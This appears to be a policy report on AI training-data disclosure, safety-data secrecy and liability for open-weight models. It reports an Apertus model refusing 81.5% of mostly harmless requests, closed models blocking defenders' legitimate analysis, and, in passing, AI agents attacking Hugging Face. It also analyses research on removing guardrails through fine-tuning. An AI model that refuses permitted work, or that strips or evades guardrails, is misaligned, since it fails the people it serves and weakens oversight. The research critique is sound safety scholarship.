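| User data | 100% | 0% | No such section; to a question about personal data, Microsoft replied that it follows the law |
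| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% | "Yes" to synthetic data, with no model named |
| Data processing | 100% | 52% | Microsoft follows the law on copyright; "Yes", it cleaned the data |

The form was easier for Apertus's developers to fill in because they used only public data and could mark the parts about other sources as not applicable. A developer can get full marks for such a part with one clear answer. Bria AI, which trained its image model on licensed data, benefited in the same way. The fairest comparison between Apertus and Phi-4 is therefore on public datasets, which both used. The Apertus team identified its public datasets, while Microsoft confirmed only that it had used some.

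The Apertus team has also published figures that the template doesn't require. Respecting authors' opt-outs removed 8% of its English data and 4% of the rest, according to a presentation by the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). A publisher can learn more from those numbers than from Microsoft's assurance that it obeys the law. However, the evaluators took marks off the Apertus summary for irrelevant material, mostly in the general information.

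Microsoft has a partial defence. It released Phi-4 in December 2024, so the EU deadline for the model is August 2027, and Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as an EU summary. Several of the document's questions, such as when the developer first used the data and whether the data includes information about consumer groups, match AB 2013 and not the EU template. Microsoft updated the document in November 2025, five weeks before California's deadline, so it may have written one document for both laws. That would explain the missing sections but not the evasive answers, since AB 2013 also covers personal information and intellectual property.

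### Whether disclosure lasts from one release to the next

A developer that publishes a good summary for one model may not do so for the next. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* reports that the Apertus 1.5 team said it had used crawlers but gave no details about them. The lab gave the model a B+ for transparency, compared with an A for its predecessor.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University helped develop, scores what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. Its 2024 edition recorded improvements, but the 2025 edition found that transparency had fallen again, with persistent gaps in disclosure about data and computing power. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) used 24 of the index's indicators to track disclosure about pretraining from one release to the next. It scored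 41 releases from 17 model families, all with public weights, giving each release one point for every indicator it met.

Open-weight releases scored 5.2 out of 24 on average, and fully open or reproducible ones scored 16.1. The highest score among the 27 open-weight releases was 10, and the lowest among the 14 others was 14. The researchers note that the gap is partly true by definition, because some points are for publishing data and code.

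In 24 comparisons between a release and the one before it, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Altogether, newer releases gained 28 points and lost 38. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases.

A model's total score can hold steady or rise even when its developer discloses less about some items. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three others, including one for the amount of compute used in final training. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama model and gave the share of each. For Llama 3.1, it explained its data processing much better but gave only the proportions of broad categories.

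A developer's score can fall even if it withdrew nothing, because Islam and Zaman counted older documents only if the developer stated that they still applied. Some losses may therefore come from a team assuming that readers would look at the previous report. Readers still cannot know whether the old description holds. The EU template deals with this by having developers name the earlier model and link to its summary. Islam and Zaman used ChatGPT to draft the scores and both checked all of them, but they did not score the releases independently of each other.

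### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers object that a detailed summary would help their rivals. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI argued in its motion to block AB 2013 that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing and training a model like its own. Good data is expensive to find, and xAI says that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

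*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that wealthy laboratories can publish good summaries because small teams of researchers and open source developers have already done so without great difficulty. This is a strong answer to complaints about cost and paperwork, but a much weaker one to the trade-secret objection. A team such as Apertus, which publishes its data anyway, has no secret to lose, while a company that has spent millions finding unusual sources does.

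The rules already protect most of what a rival would want. The EU template does not require the exact mixture of sources, the names of licensed datasets or the details of how a developer selects its data. California's lawyers say that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret that AB 2013 would make it publish. Much of what developers leave out also has little commercial value. A crawler normally gives its name to every website it visits, and anyone can download any version of Common Crawl. The trade secret objection is most convincing for the list of scraped domains, since a rival could copy a well-chosen list. The Commission limited that list to the top 10% partly for this reason.

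Developers may also stay vague to avoid being sued. Blankvoort and colleagues think this is one reason companies became more secretive about data. According to their August assessment, no summary mentioned any of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary doesn't list any scraped domains.

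Fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to exempt developers from disclosing their training data, because the EU requires summaries of that data partly so that rights holders can enforce their rights. A company that used data unlawfully should not be able to avoid a claim by hiding the evidence. But an honest developer that names a disputed source may face expensive lawsuits, including some it would win, while a competitor that gives only a vague summary avoids them. Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by holding every developer to the same level of detail.

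### What a summary cannot establish

Even a perfect summary would rarely show whether a developer used a particular work. Suppose an illustrator sells prints on her own website. If a large company scraped the site, its summary would list her domain only if it was among the top 10% by size, which is unlikely for a small site. Even then, she would not know which pictures the company had used. If her domain was not listed, her work might still have reached the model through Common Crawl or another site that had copied it. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

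The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the disclosure form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work. A rights holder could still take the developer to court.

Summaries are even less informative about hazardous text. Developers have to describe how they removed illegal content, but a scientific paper about a dangerous virus is usually legal. O'Brien and colleagues filtered such papers out of their pretraining data, but the EU summary doesn't require developers to say whether they did the same. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether and why they cleaned their data, but a few general words about quality and safety might be enough.

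Researchers also want to know whether a model's training data included the questions in a test, since the model could then score well by reproducing memorized answers. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined met their standard for reporting this overlap, and neither the EU template nor AB 2013 specifically requires developers to report it.

A summary is most useful when it names a public dataset that outsiders can inspect. Whitmer and Rashkovich give the example of a widely used dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, which was possible only because they could look inside the dataset.

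## Whether publishing training data weakens guardrails

Outsiders who can download a training dataset sometimes find problems that its makers missed. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5 billion image-caption pairs that the German non-profit LAION released in March 2022. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in the dataset, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

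Discoveries like this are a strong argument for publishing training data. But some researchers argue that publishing the examples developers use for safety training makes guardrails easier to remove.

### What outsiders find in pretraining data

The suspected links made up at most about one in every 1.5 million pairs in LAION-5B, so finding them required searching the whole collection. A random sample of 100,000 pairs would have had roughly a 6% chance of including any. A training-data summary would not have listed them, because LAION did not know about them.

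Publication also had drawbacks. For 21 months, anyone could use the same list of links to look for the material, and LAION's withdrawal did not affect existing copies or models already trained on it. But keeping a dataset secret doesn't remove harmful material from it. Google trained its image generator Imagen on an earlier LAION collection and private datasets, and outsiders could examine only the LAION collection.

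The Pile is a similar case for copyright. EleutherAI released this 886-gigabyte collection of English text at the end of 2020 and named its 22 parts. One of them, Books3, came from a pirate website. A Danish anti-piracy group forced Books3 offline in July 2023, although copies still circulate. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released Common Pile, which contains only works whose licences permit AI training. People had to check every entry. Models trained on Common Pile performed about as well as Llama 2, which was then two years old.

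Published training data also helps researchers investigate models whose data is secret. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel can try "membership inference", which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a text. Researchers can measure how often such guesses are right only if they know what the training data contained. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) checks guesses about the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models against the pretraining data that the institute published. The smaller models were trained on 4 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, mathematics, code and encyclopaedia articles.

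Stanford HAI's James Landay adds that researchers without the data cannot study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the model represents different populations.

### What outsiders find in safety-training data

Apertus 1.5 and OLMo 3 show what people can learn when developers also publish fine-tuning data. Xu and colleagues report that only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in the first stage of fine-tuning for Apertus 1.5 were refusals (0.4%). The team therefore relied mainly on later stages to make the model safe.

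Those later stages made the model much too cautious. The 8-billion-weight model refused 3.6% of a set of difficult but mostly harmless requests after the first stage and 81.5% at the end of training. Some of those requests deserved a refusal, so the final figure overstates the problem, but the increase is striking. Most of it came when the team trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The team has published those pairs and copies of the model from each stage, so anyone can look for the examples that caused the change.

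Outsiders have also built on OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, identified the examples that came from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and replaced them with its own safety data. The researchers noticed that their own data paired short requests almost entirely with refusals, so they added harmless short requests to balance it. Someone who sees only the finished model may notice that it refuses too many short requests, but cannot easily tell why.

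Published safety data can also give readers reason to doubt a safety score. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on the model, includes results on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around guardrails. A reviewer of *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a paper about detecting harmful requests, pointed out that WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix draw on the same collection of conversations, so a system trained on one may do well on the other partly because the style is familiar. The researchers agreed, tested their detector again on 412 prompts chosen to differ from the training data, and reported that it still outperformed rival detectors. The same overlap might inflate Olmo 3's score, and readers can raise that possibility only because they know what is in its safety-training data.

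Reading the training data does not explain everything a model does. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it, especially in less common languages. Xu and colleagues checked the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that named another company as the model's maker. They suspect that the cause is text written by other models, which can pass on traits that a reader would not notice.

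### The experiment behind the advice to keep safety data secret

The main evidence for keeping training data secret comes from *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines whether guardrails last longer when the safety-training data differs from the data people later use for fine-tuning.

The researchers started with Llama 2 models that had no safety training and simultaneously taught them to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. The complete safety set had 7,774 prompts from the public BeaverTails dataset. From this they made smaller sets of 1,000 or 5,000 examples, choosing those most similar to the later fine-tuning data, those least similar, or a random selection.

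They then fine-tuned the resulting models on four other datasets. One contained harmful requests with harmful answers. Another contained ordinary examples that do unusual damage to guardrails. The other two were a general set of 52,000 instructions and a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. After each round, a separate model judged the answers to a standard set of harmful requests:

harmfulness score = unsafe answers ÷ all answers

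In some runs, the researchers mixed extra safety examples into the fine-tuning data as a defence. The table gives harmfulness scores for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The high- and low-similarity sets each had 5,000 examples.

| Later fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | High-similarity set | Low-similarity set | Complete set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 7.00% | 6.67% | 3.33% |
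| Harmful requests and answers | No | 67.00% | 69.67% | 64.00% |
| Harmful requests and answers | Yes | 46.67% | 40.67% | 44.33% |
| General instructions | No | 44.67% | 39.67% | 32.33% |
| General instructions | Yes | 27.67% | 17.33% | 21.67% |
| Chat summaries | No | 39.00% | 35.67% | 29.67% |
| Chat summaries | Yes | 4.33% | 2.00% | 2.67% |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that low similarity between a model's safety-training data and the data later used to fine-tune it makes guardrails more durable and lowers harmfulness by up to 10.33 points. They call keeping safety-training data confidential "a crucial preventative measure", because an attacker who has it could fine-tune the model on similar data.

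### How strong the result is

The 10.33-point figure matches the difference between 27.67% and 17.33% in the table. That difference came from tests that used harmless fine-tuning data and an added defence, which an attacker would not use. With deliberately harmful data and no defence, the low-similarity model did slightly worse than the high-similarity one.

The paper also reports larger gaps. For the same Llama model, the unusually damaging ordinary examples produced an 11-point gap when the researchers added safety examples. A small Gemma 2 model with only 1,000 safety examples had a 20-point gap after fine-tuning on chat summaries (88.33% against 68.33%). But the high-similarity version did worse than a version with no safety training, which scored 75%, so part of the 20-point gap may be chance.

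The paper gives no error ranges, but a rough calculation is possible. Nearly every score is a multiple of one third of a percentage point, which suggests a test of 300 requests. If so, the margin of error for the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ is about:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/300 + p₂(1 − p₂)/300)

The difference between 27.67% and 17.33% is 10.3 ± 6.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 4 to 17 points. For general instructions without the defence, the difference is 5 ± 7.9 points, which is consistent with no effect. These ranges are approximate because the calculation treats the answers as independent and ignores variation between training runs.

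The results are much more consistent in direction than in size. The paper's tables allow 48 comparisons between a high- and a low-similarity set, across two Llama 2 and two Gemma 2 models, and the low-similarity model was safer in 47. Many of these comparisons start from the same models, so they are not independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Some of the gap existed before the later fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, the larger Llama model averaged 16.67% harmfulness after high-similarity safety training and 10.33% after low-similarity training. The smaller Gemma model averaged 32.33% and 23.33%. These two models seem to have learned to refuse better from the low-similarity examples, which is different from their refusals being more durable. The smaller Llama model is a better test of durability because its two versions were almost equally harmful before the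 later fine-tuning.

The amount of safety data may matter more than its similarity. Without an added defence, the smaller Llama model did better on all four fine-tuning datasets when its safety training used the complete set, which includes the most similar examples, than when it used only the 5,000 least similar. The choice of safety data reduced the damage from fine-tuning but did not prevent it, since fine-tuning on general instructions raised harmfulness by 33 points even in the low-similarity version.

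Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) published the study in the proceedings of a major computational linguistics conference in July, with the same 10.33-point figure in the abstract. An earlier submission to the conference, also titled *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, added a test on a small Qwen model. As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the results.

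### The case for secrecy, step by step

Hsiung and colleagues compared similar with dissimilar data, and did not compare public with secret data. To get from their results to their advice on confidentiality takes several further steps. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Guardrails weaken more when later fine-tuning data resembles the safety-training data.
2. An attacker who can read the safety-training data can make closer matches than one who cannot.
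3. The attacker has no equally easy way to remove the guardrails without it.
4. The developer can actually keep the relevant information secret.
5. The added protection is worth more than the scrutiny that secrecy prevents.

The experiments give moderate support to the first step. However, the researchers varied the safety data and kept the fine-tuning data fixed, whereas an attacker can vary only the fine-tuning data because the model's safety training is already finished. Similarity may matter just as much in the attacker's situation, but the main experiment did not test this.

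The second step is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by giving two teams the same model, time and computing budget, and giving only one of them the safety-training data. If the team with the data did much more damage, that would be direct evidence for keeping such data confidential.

A preliminary experiment by Hsiung and colleagues themselves is evidence against the third step. They used ordinary public data to raise the harmfulness of Meta's Llama 2 chat model from 0% to about 56%. Meta had described the model's safety training but had not released the data used for it, so keeping that data secret did not prevent the damage.

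A developer may also be unable to keep the relevant information secret. Many developers can use the same public safety datasets, as the Allen Institute did with WildGuardMix. A chatbot's refusals also give some indication of what its developer taught it. The researchers built a guardrail like that of the Llama 2 chat model using the model's responses to the BeaverTails prompts. They considered the result close enough to use as a substitute, though it is unclear how closely the responses matched Meta's real data.

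Secrecy made the researchers' own work harder. They write that they could not assess the durability of leading models' guardrails from scratch because the full pipelines behind most of those models were not public. They also had to use membership inference to estimate whether Llama 2 had already been trained on their fine-tuning examples, which they could have looked up if the training data had been published.

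### Downloaded weights and hosted fine-tuning

Whether secrecy helps depends on how much risk publishing the safety-training data would add, which depends on how often attackers would succeed without it. Attackers who have downloaded the weights already succeed very often. Hossain and colleagues defeated the guardrails of all 21 open-weight models they tested, including versions of Llama. If a determined attacker succeeds 98% of the time without the data, publishing it can add at most two percentage points to that rate. The data might save some time or computing, but others have already removed guardrails in minutes.

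The Apertus team publishes a base version of each model, saved before the model is trained to refuse requests. Hiding the safety-training data would do little to stop someone who can download this version, which never had guardrails. Xu and colleagues describe the removal of safety behaviour as a risk of open weights, and do not list their published data as a cause.

The case for keeping safety-training data secret is stronger when a company keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers. The company can then reject explicitly harmful training data, which is the easiest means of weakening the guardrails. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that harmless-looking data can still weaken the guardrails of a hosted model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, even though the company screens uploads. A customer who knew the safety-training data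 might choose harmless-looking data that does more damage. Without that knowledge, such attempts may fail often enough for secrecy to make a difference, but nobody has measured how often they succeed.

The company also has better protections than secrecy. Hsiung and colleagues suggest comparing each customer's data with the model's safety-training data, then refusing the job or using a model whose safety data is less similar to the customer's. The company can also test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it and keep its usual filters in place. These protections work even if the safety data is public. They may miss some attacks, so a company with a hosted service could reasonably keep its safety data confidential as an extra precaution.

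Secrecy also disadvantages honest users of open-weight models. A hospital, for example, might accidentally weaken a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it on the hospital's own records. If the developer publishes its safety-training data, the hospital can compare that data with its records beforehand and choose another model if the two are too similar. It can also mix the original safety examples into its fine-tuning data. *GradShield* (2026) lists this as an established type of defence, and the table shows that it can work very well. For the model trained on the complete safety set, it cut harmfulness after the chat-summary task from 29.67% to 2.67%. The hospital could instead use somebody else's public safety examples, as Hsiung and colleagues did, so the developer's own data is useful but not essential.

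The evidence gives little reason to keep ordinary safety-training data secret once the weights are public. This conclusion goes against the researchers' advice but is consistent with their measurements. It would change if tamper-resistant training improved so much that attackers usually failed without the data.

### Different data, different answers

Hsiung and colleagues studied safety-training examples, so their advice should not be stretched to cover everything a developer trains on or tests with.

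Publishing pretraining data should have little effect on guardrails. If the developer filtered out hazardous text, the published version lacks it too, and if not, the model has probably already learned it. Copyright, medical privacy or illegal images can still be good reasons to withhold some of the data. The Apertus team avoided many of these problems by using only openly available data and removing personal information and toxic text. A developer that trained on confidential patient records could not publish them, even if they would be very useful to an auditor.

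Most refusals in safety-training data contain nothing an attacker could use. A typical answer in the BeaverTails-based set says that the model cannot help and briefly explains why. But developers also train on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and the unsafe answer may contain dangerous help. Developers should check those answers before publishing and remove any that give real help with a weapon or a cyberattack. They can still publish the request, the safe answer and a note about what they removed. Outsiders could then see which subjects the safety training covered and which it left out.

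**Red-team prompts** are requests that testers write to make a model fail. A prompt that gets around one model's guardrails may work on others, including closed models, so publishing it immediately could help attackers. A company can fix a closed model before publishing the prompt. Old copies of an open-weight model will stay vulnerable, but attackers can remove those models' guardrails anyway, so the greater concern is the effect on closed models. Public prompts also become less useful as tests once developers train on them. The Apertus team did not use most of its public safety tests to refine the model, so that the results would remain informative.

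Xu and colleagues also had people test by hand whether Apertus would help with weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. They withheld the criteria for those tests because the criteria could help someone with malicious aims. This is consistent with the team's commitment to releasing all its training data, since the model was not trained on the criteria.

The case for secrecy is strongest for hazardous text that a developer has filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology, and expected attackers to have trouble assembling good material for those attempts. A developer that published the documents it had removed would save attackers that trouble. A ready-made collection is more useful than scattered papers, even though many of the documents are still publicly available. The developer can instead report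 which subjects it filtered, how many documents it removed and how the model then performed. An auditor who needs to know whether the filter worked could examine the documents under supervision.

### Publication, vetted access and summaries

A developer that won't publish a dataset can still let approved outsiders examine it, which gives them more information than a training-data summary does.

| | Full publication | Vetted access | Summary |
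|---|---|---|---|
| Who can examine the data | Anyone | Approved researchers | Nobody outside the developer |
| Finding rare problems, such as the links in LAION-5B | Anyone can search | Approved researchers can search | Possible only if the developer finds and reports them |
| Checking somebody else's finding | Anyone can repeat the work | Another researcher needs approval | Not possible |
| If the data proves dangerous | Copies remain in circulation | The developer can end access, but copies may have leaked | The data has not left the developer |
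| Reasonable use | Lawfully shareable pretraining data; most safety-training data | Unsafe answers, recent red-team prompts, removed hazardous text | Data that the developer may not share with outsiders |

The last row is a judgement based on the risks described above, since no study has compared the three approaches directly.

Developers can combine open publication with restricted access. The Apertus team publishes its training data and a summary in the EU's format, but shares the report on its manual tests only on request. It also gave outside evaluators early access to model versions altered not to refuse requests, so they could judge the models' capabilities. This is close to vetted access, although it applies to test results and models rather than a secret training dataset.

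Vetted access to data could work like access to medical records. Researchers would search the data on a secure computer and take away only their results, after someone had checked them for dangerous material. This would reduce the chance of a leak but also limit what researchers could do. For example, the secure computer might have enough computing power to search for a phrase, but not to train small models with and without part of the data.

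Who chooses the researchers matters as much as security. As with vetted access to weights, a developer that controls access can choose its own critics, and if they need its approval to publish, it can delay embarrassing results. A regulator or an independent scientific body could instead choose the researchers and guarantee their right to publish everything except details that would help an attacker.

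Even a fair process for selecting who gets access to training data has difficulty uncovering unexpected problems, because applicants usually have to explain what they are looking for and why they need the data. LAION-5B was public, so the Stanford group could search it without first persuading LAION that there was anything to find.

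## Who is responsible after release

Accountability means having to answer for a harm and facing a consequence for failing to do so, such as paying compensation or losing the right to sell a product. Disclosure only supplies information, so publishing a safety report, even an excellent one, does not by itself determine whether a developer must compensate a person its model injures.

One company usually trains a closed model, runs it and can switch it off. An open-weight release spreads these roles among several people. In June 2022, for example, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model from EleutherAI, on millions of posts from a hateful message board on 4chan. He ran the result, GPT-4chan, as a bot on the same board, where most people did not know they were arguing with a program. He also posted the weights on Hugging Face.

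| Role | In the GPT-4chan case | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | EleutherAI | Training, testing and the decision to publish |
| Dataset publisher | Researchers who had earlier published the posts | What the dataset contains and who can get it |
| Downstream modifier | Kilcher | The alteration, and whether to share it |
| Hosting platform | Hugging Face | Whether its site offers the files |
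| Deployer, who puts the model into service | Kilcher | Where the model runs, with what filters and monitoring |
| User | Anyone who downloaded and ran the model | What they ask for and what they do with the answer |

It seems fair to hold people responsible for the decisions they controlled. EleutherAI decided to publish GPT-J but did not control what Kilcher did with it. This principle is hard to apply because the people closest to a harm are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so victims and regulators turn to the original developer. Many people also modify released models, and the Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone.

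### What licences can do

A licence lets people use a model on stated conditions. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow almost any use and mainly require people who pass the model on to keep the copyright notice. Meta's Llama licence is stricter. Besides the limit on very large companies, it forbids using Llama to train competing models and restricts some uses and regions, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Responsible-AI licences, such as BLOOM's, allow most uses but list forbidden ones, and require anyone who shares the model to pass on the same restrictions.

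The Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects, released a newer permissive licence, OpenMDW 1.1, on 28 May 2026. It grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law in a single file, so a developer doesn't need separate licences for weights, data and code. People who alter the model don't have to publish their changes. But users lose their rights under the licence if they join a lawsuit claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright. An illustrator who used such a model in her work would have to give it up if she sued over her drawings in its training data. Comparable clauses in open source licences typically cover only patent claims, according to TechTarget. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told the outlet that some in the open source community may think including copyright goes too far.

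Use restrictions are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Llama although its licence prohibited military use. Even if Meta could prove this, it would struggle to get a remedy against a foreign army.

It is also unclear whether a copyright licence can bind people who use model weights at all. Such a licence binds people because they would otherwise have no right to copy the work. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data" and contains nothing that copyright protects. If he is right, a developer would have to rely on contract law or some other right to enforce its terms. Somebody who clicked "accept" before downloading may have made a contract, but a person who got the file from a friend probably hasn't.

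Licences also protect developers. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that developers almost always license open models "as is", with no warranty and no promise to pay if something goes wrong. If a vendor builds such a model into a payroll product, the customer will therefore seek a remedy from the vendor. But customers often don't know which models a product contains, because vendors' component lists were designed for software and may leave models out. The article suggests that customers ask vendors to commit to outcomes instead, such as fixing faults and warning customers about them.

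An "as is" clause applies only between the developer and those who accept the licence, so it cannot by itself waive the rights of an injured third party who did not accept it. Many of the strongest open models also come with no use restrictions to enforce. The Manhattan Institute found that, among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American ones had Apache or MIT licences, which do not restrict use.

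### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, but does not specify when a modifier becomes one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's answer. A modifier becomes the provider of the altered model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission compares amounts of computing:

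compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

The smaller Apertus model took about 9 × 10²³ operations to train, so a modifier would have to exceed a threshold of 3 × 10²³. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 6.3 trillion tokens of further training, using the earlier formula of six operations per weight per token. A hospital that fine-tuned Apertus on 100 million tokens of its own records would use about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 60,000th of the threshold.

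Some modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. They use a third of a fixed figure instead:

- for a model with systemic risk, ⅓ × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations;
- for any other general-purpose model, ⅓ × 10²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations.

If the Apertus team had kept its figures secret, the threshold for modifying the smaller model would have been nine times lower, at about 700 billion tokens. So a modifier can become subject to the Act with less training when the original developer withholds its figures.

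A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on a provider's duties, but its documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test. It uses computing power as the measure because a larger modification usually involves more data and changes the model more. This is sensible for documentation, since a hospital that made a small change would have little to document. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little of it and can greatly increase what criminals can do with the model.

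The guidelines leave some room to treat someone who modifies a model using less than a third of its original compute as a provider, since the rule depends on whether the change is significant and the one-third figure is only indicative. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more strictly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, more recent answers from the AI Office tie responsibility to both the degree of modification and control over the resulting system.

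*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, outlines ways for companies that work together to divide these duties by contract. Someone who downloads the weights usually negotiates no such contract. The original developer remains the only provider after most small changes. If the model has systemic risk, the developer should account for the removal of guardrails in its risk assessment, because the Act's recitals name this as a source of risk. The guidelines expressly exclude liability law, so they do not decide who must compensate a victim.

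### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made original developers responsible for altered copies of their models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It concerned "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage.

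As it stood in July 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have barred developers from making a covered model or its derivatives publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that they would cause or enable such a harm (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The bill's definition of derivatives included exact copies, copies that people had altered or fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, copies combined with other software. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with more computing than that, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model.

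The SB 1047 threshold differs from the European one. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train. The company would have become the responsible developer under SB 1047, but its modification falls short of the EU threshold for that model, 6.7 × 10²⁵. Removing a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars falls far below both thresholds, and under SB 1047 the altered copy would have remained a derivative of the original developer's model.

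Open-model developers objected that they could not control what strangers did with their models. An early draft required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, even after later modifications. Developers who could not rule them out had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model. Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so on its face this requirement would have made many open releases impossible.

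Legislators changed the bill in several ways:

- They limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls.
- They added the threshold above which a fine-tuner, and not the original developer, is responsible.
- They replaced the advance determination with a duty to take reasonable care.
- They narrowed the penalties. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, by a blogger on AI, the state could seek fines for a lack of reasonable care only if it caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise it could only ask a court to order changes.

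The amendments answered the objection about shutdown but not the broader complaint, because developers would still have had to consider before release what other people might do with altered copies. That is a burden but not an impossible one, since OpenAI did much the same for gpt-oss when it altered the model itself and measured the result. Newsom made a different objection in his veto message, criticising the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

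### What hosting platforms can do

After GPT-4chan appeared, more than 300 people signed a petition condemning Kilcher's experiment. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion on the model's page, which was unusual for the site. Existing copies still worked, but disabling the model made it harder for newcomers to find.

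Platforms still make most such decisions under their own policies. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as its provider. Someone who has only removed the model's refusals usually falls below the one-third threshold, and so isn't a provider either. For the most common kind of stripped model, the AI Act may therefore place no provider duties on the person who altered it or the site that distributes it.

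Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban covers systems designed for this purpose and those that a provider markets without reasonable safety measures against it. A website that offers an image model with its safeguards removed as a service would probably break this rule. Releasing only the weights might not, because the ban applies to AI systems and the Act treats a model as one component of a system.

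A platform that went further and refused every model without guardrails would remove useful material. The base version of Apertus has never had guardrails, and researchers need altered models to run worst-case evaluations. Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face staff's requests for help analysing the attack, according to the Manhattan Institute. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own servers.

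A better rule would depend on what the altered model can do. A platform could require uploaders to name the original model and state whether they had weakened its refusals. It could then restrict copies of models that have shown dangerous capabilities in tests and allow copies of weaker ones. The rule would work only if the developer or someone else had tested the original properly, which is still rare.

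### Negligence and strict liability

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the possible loss, and P is how much the precaution reduces the chance of that loss. If a $1 million evaluation would lower the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point, the expected saving is $5 million, and a developer that skips the evaluation has probably been careless. In practice nobody knows P with much confidence.

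Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving a model away does not excuse carelessness. He compares special protection for open developers to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits because they did good. A hospital that treats patients for free must still treat them with reasonable care. The comparison is a convincing argument that open developers have a duty of care, though a court could still consider the public benefits of openness when deciding what care was reasonable.

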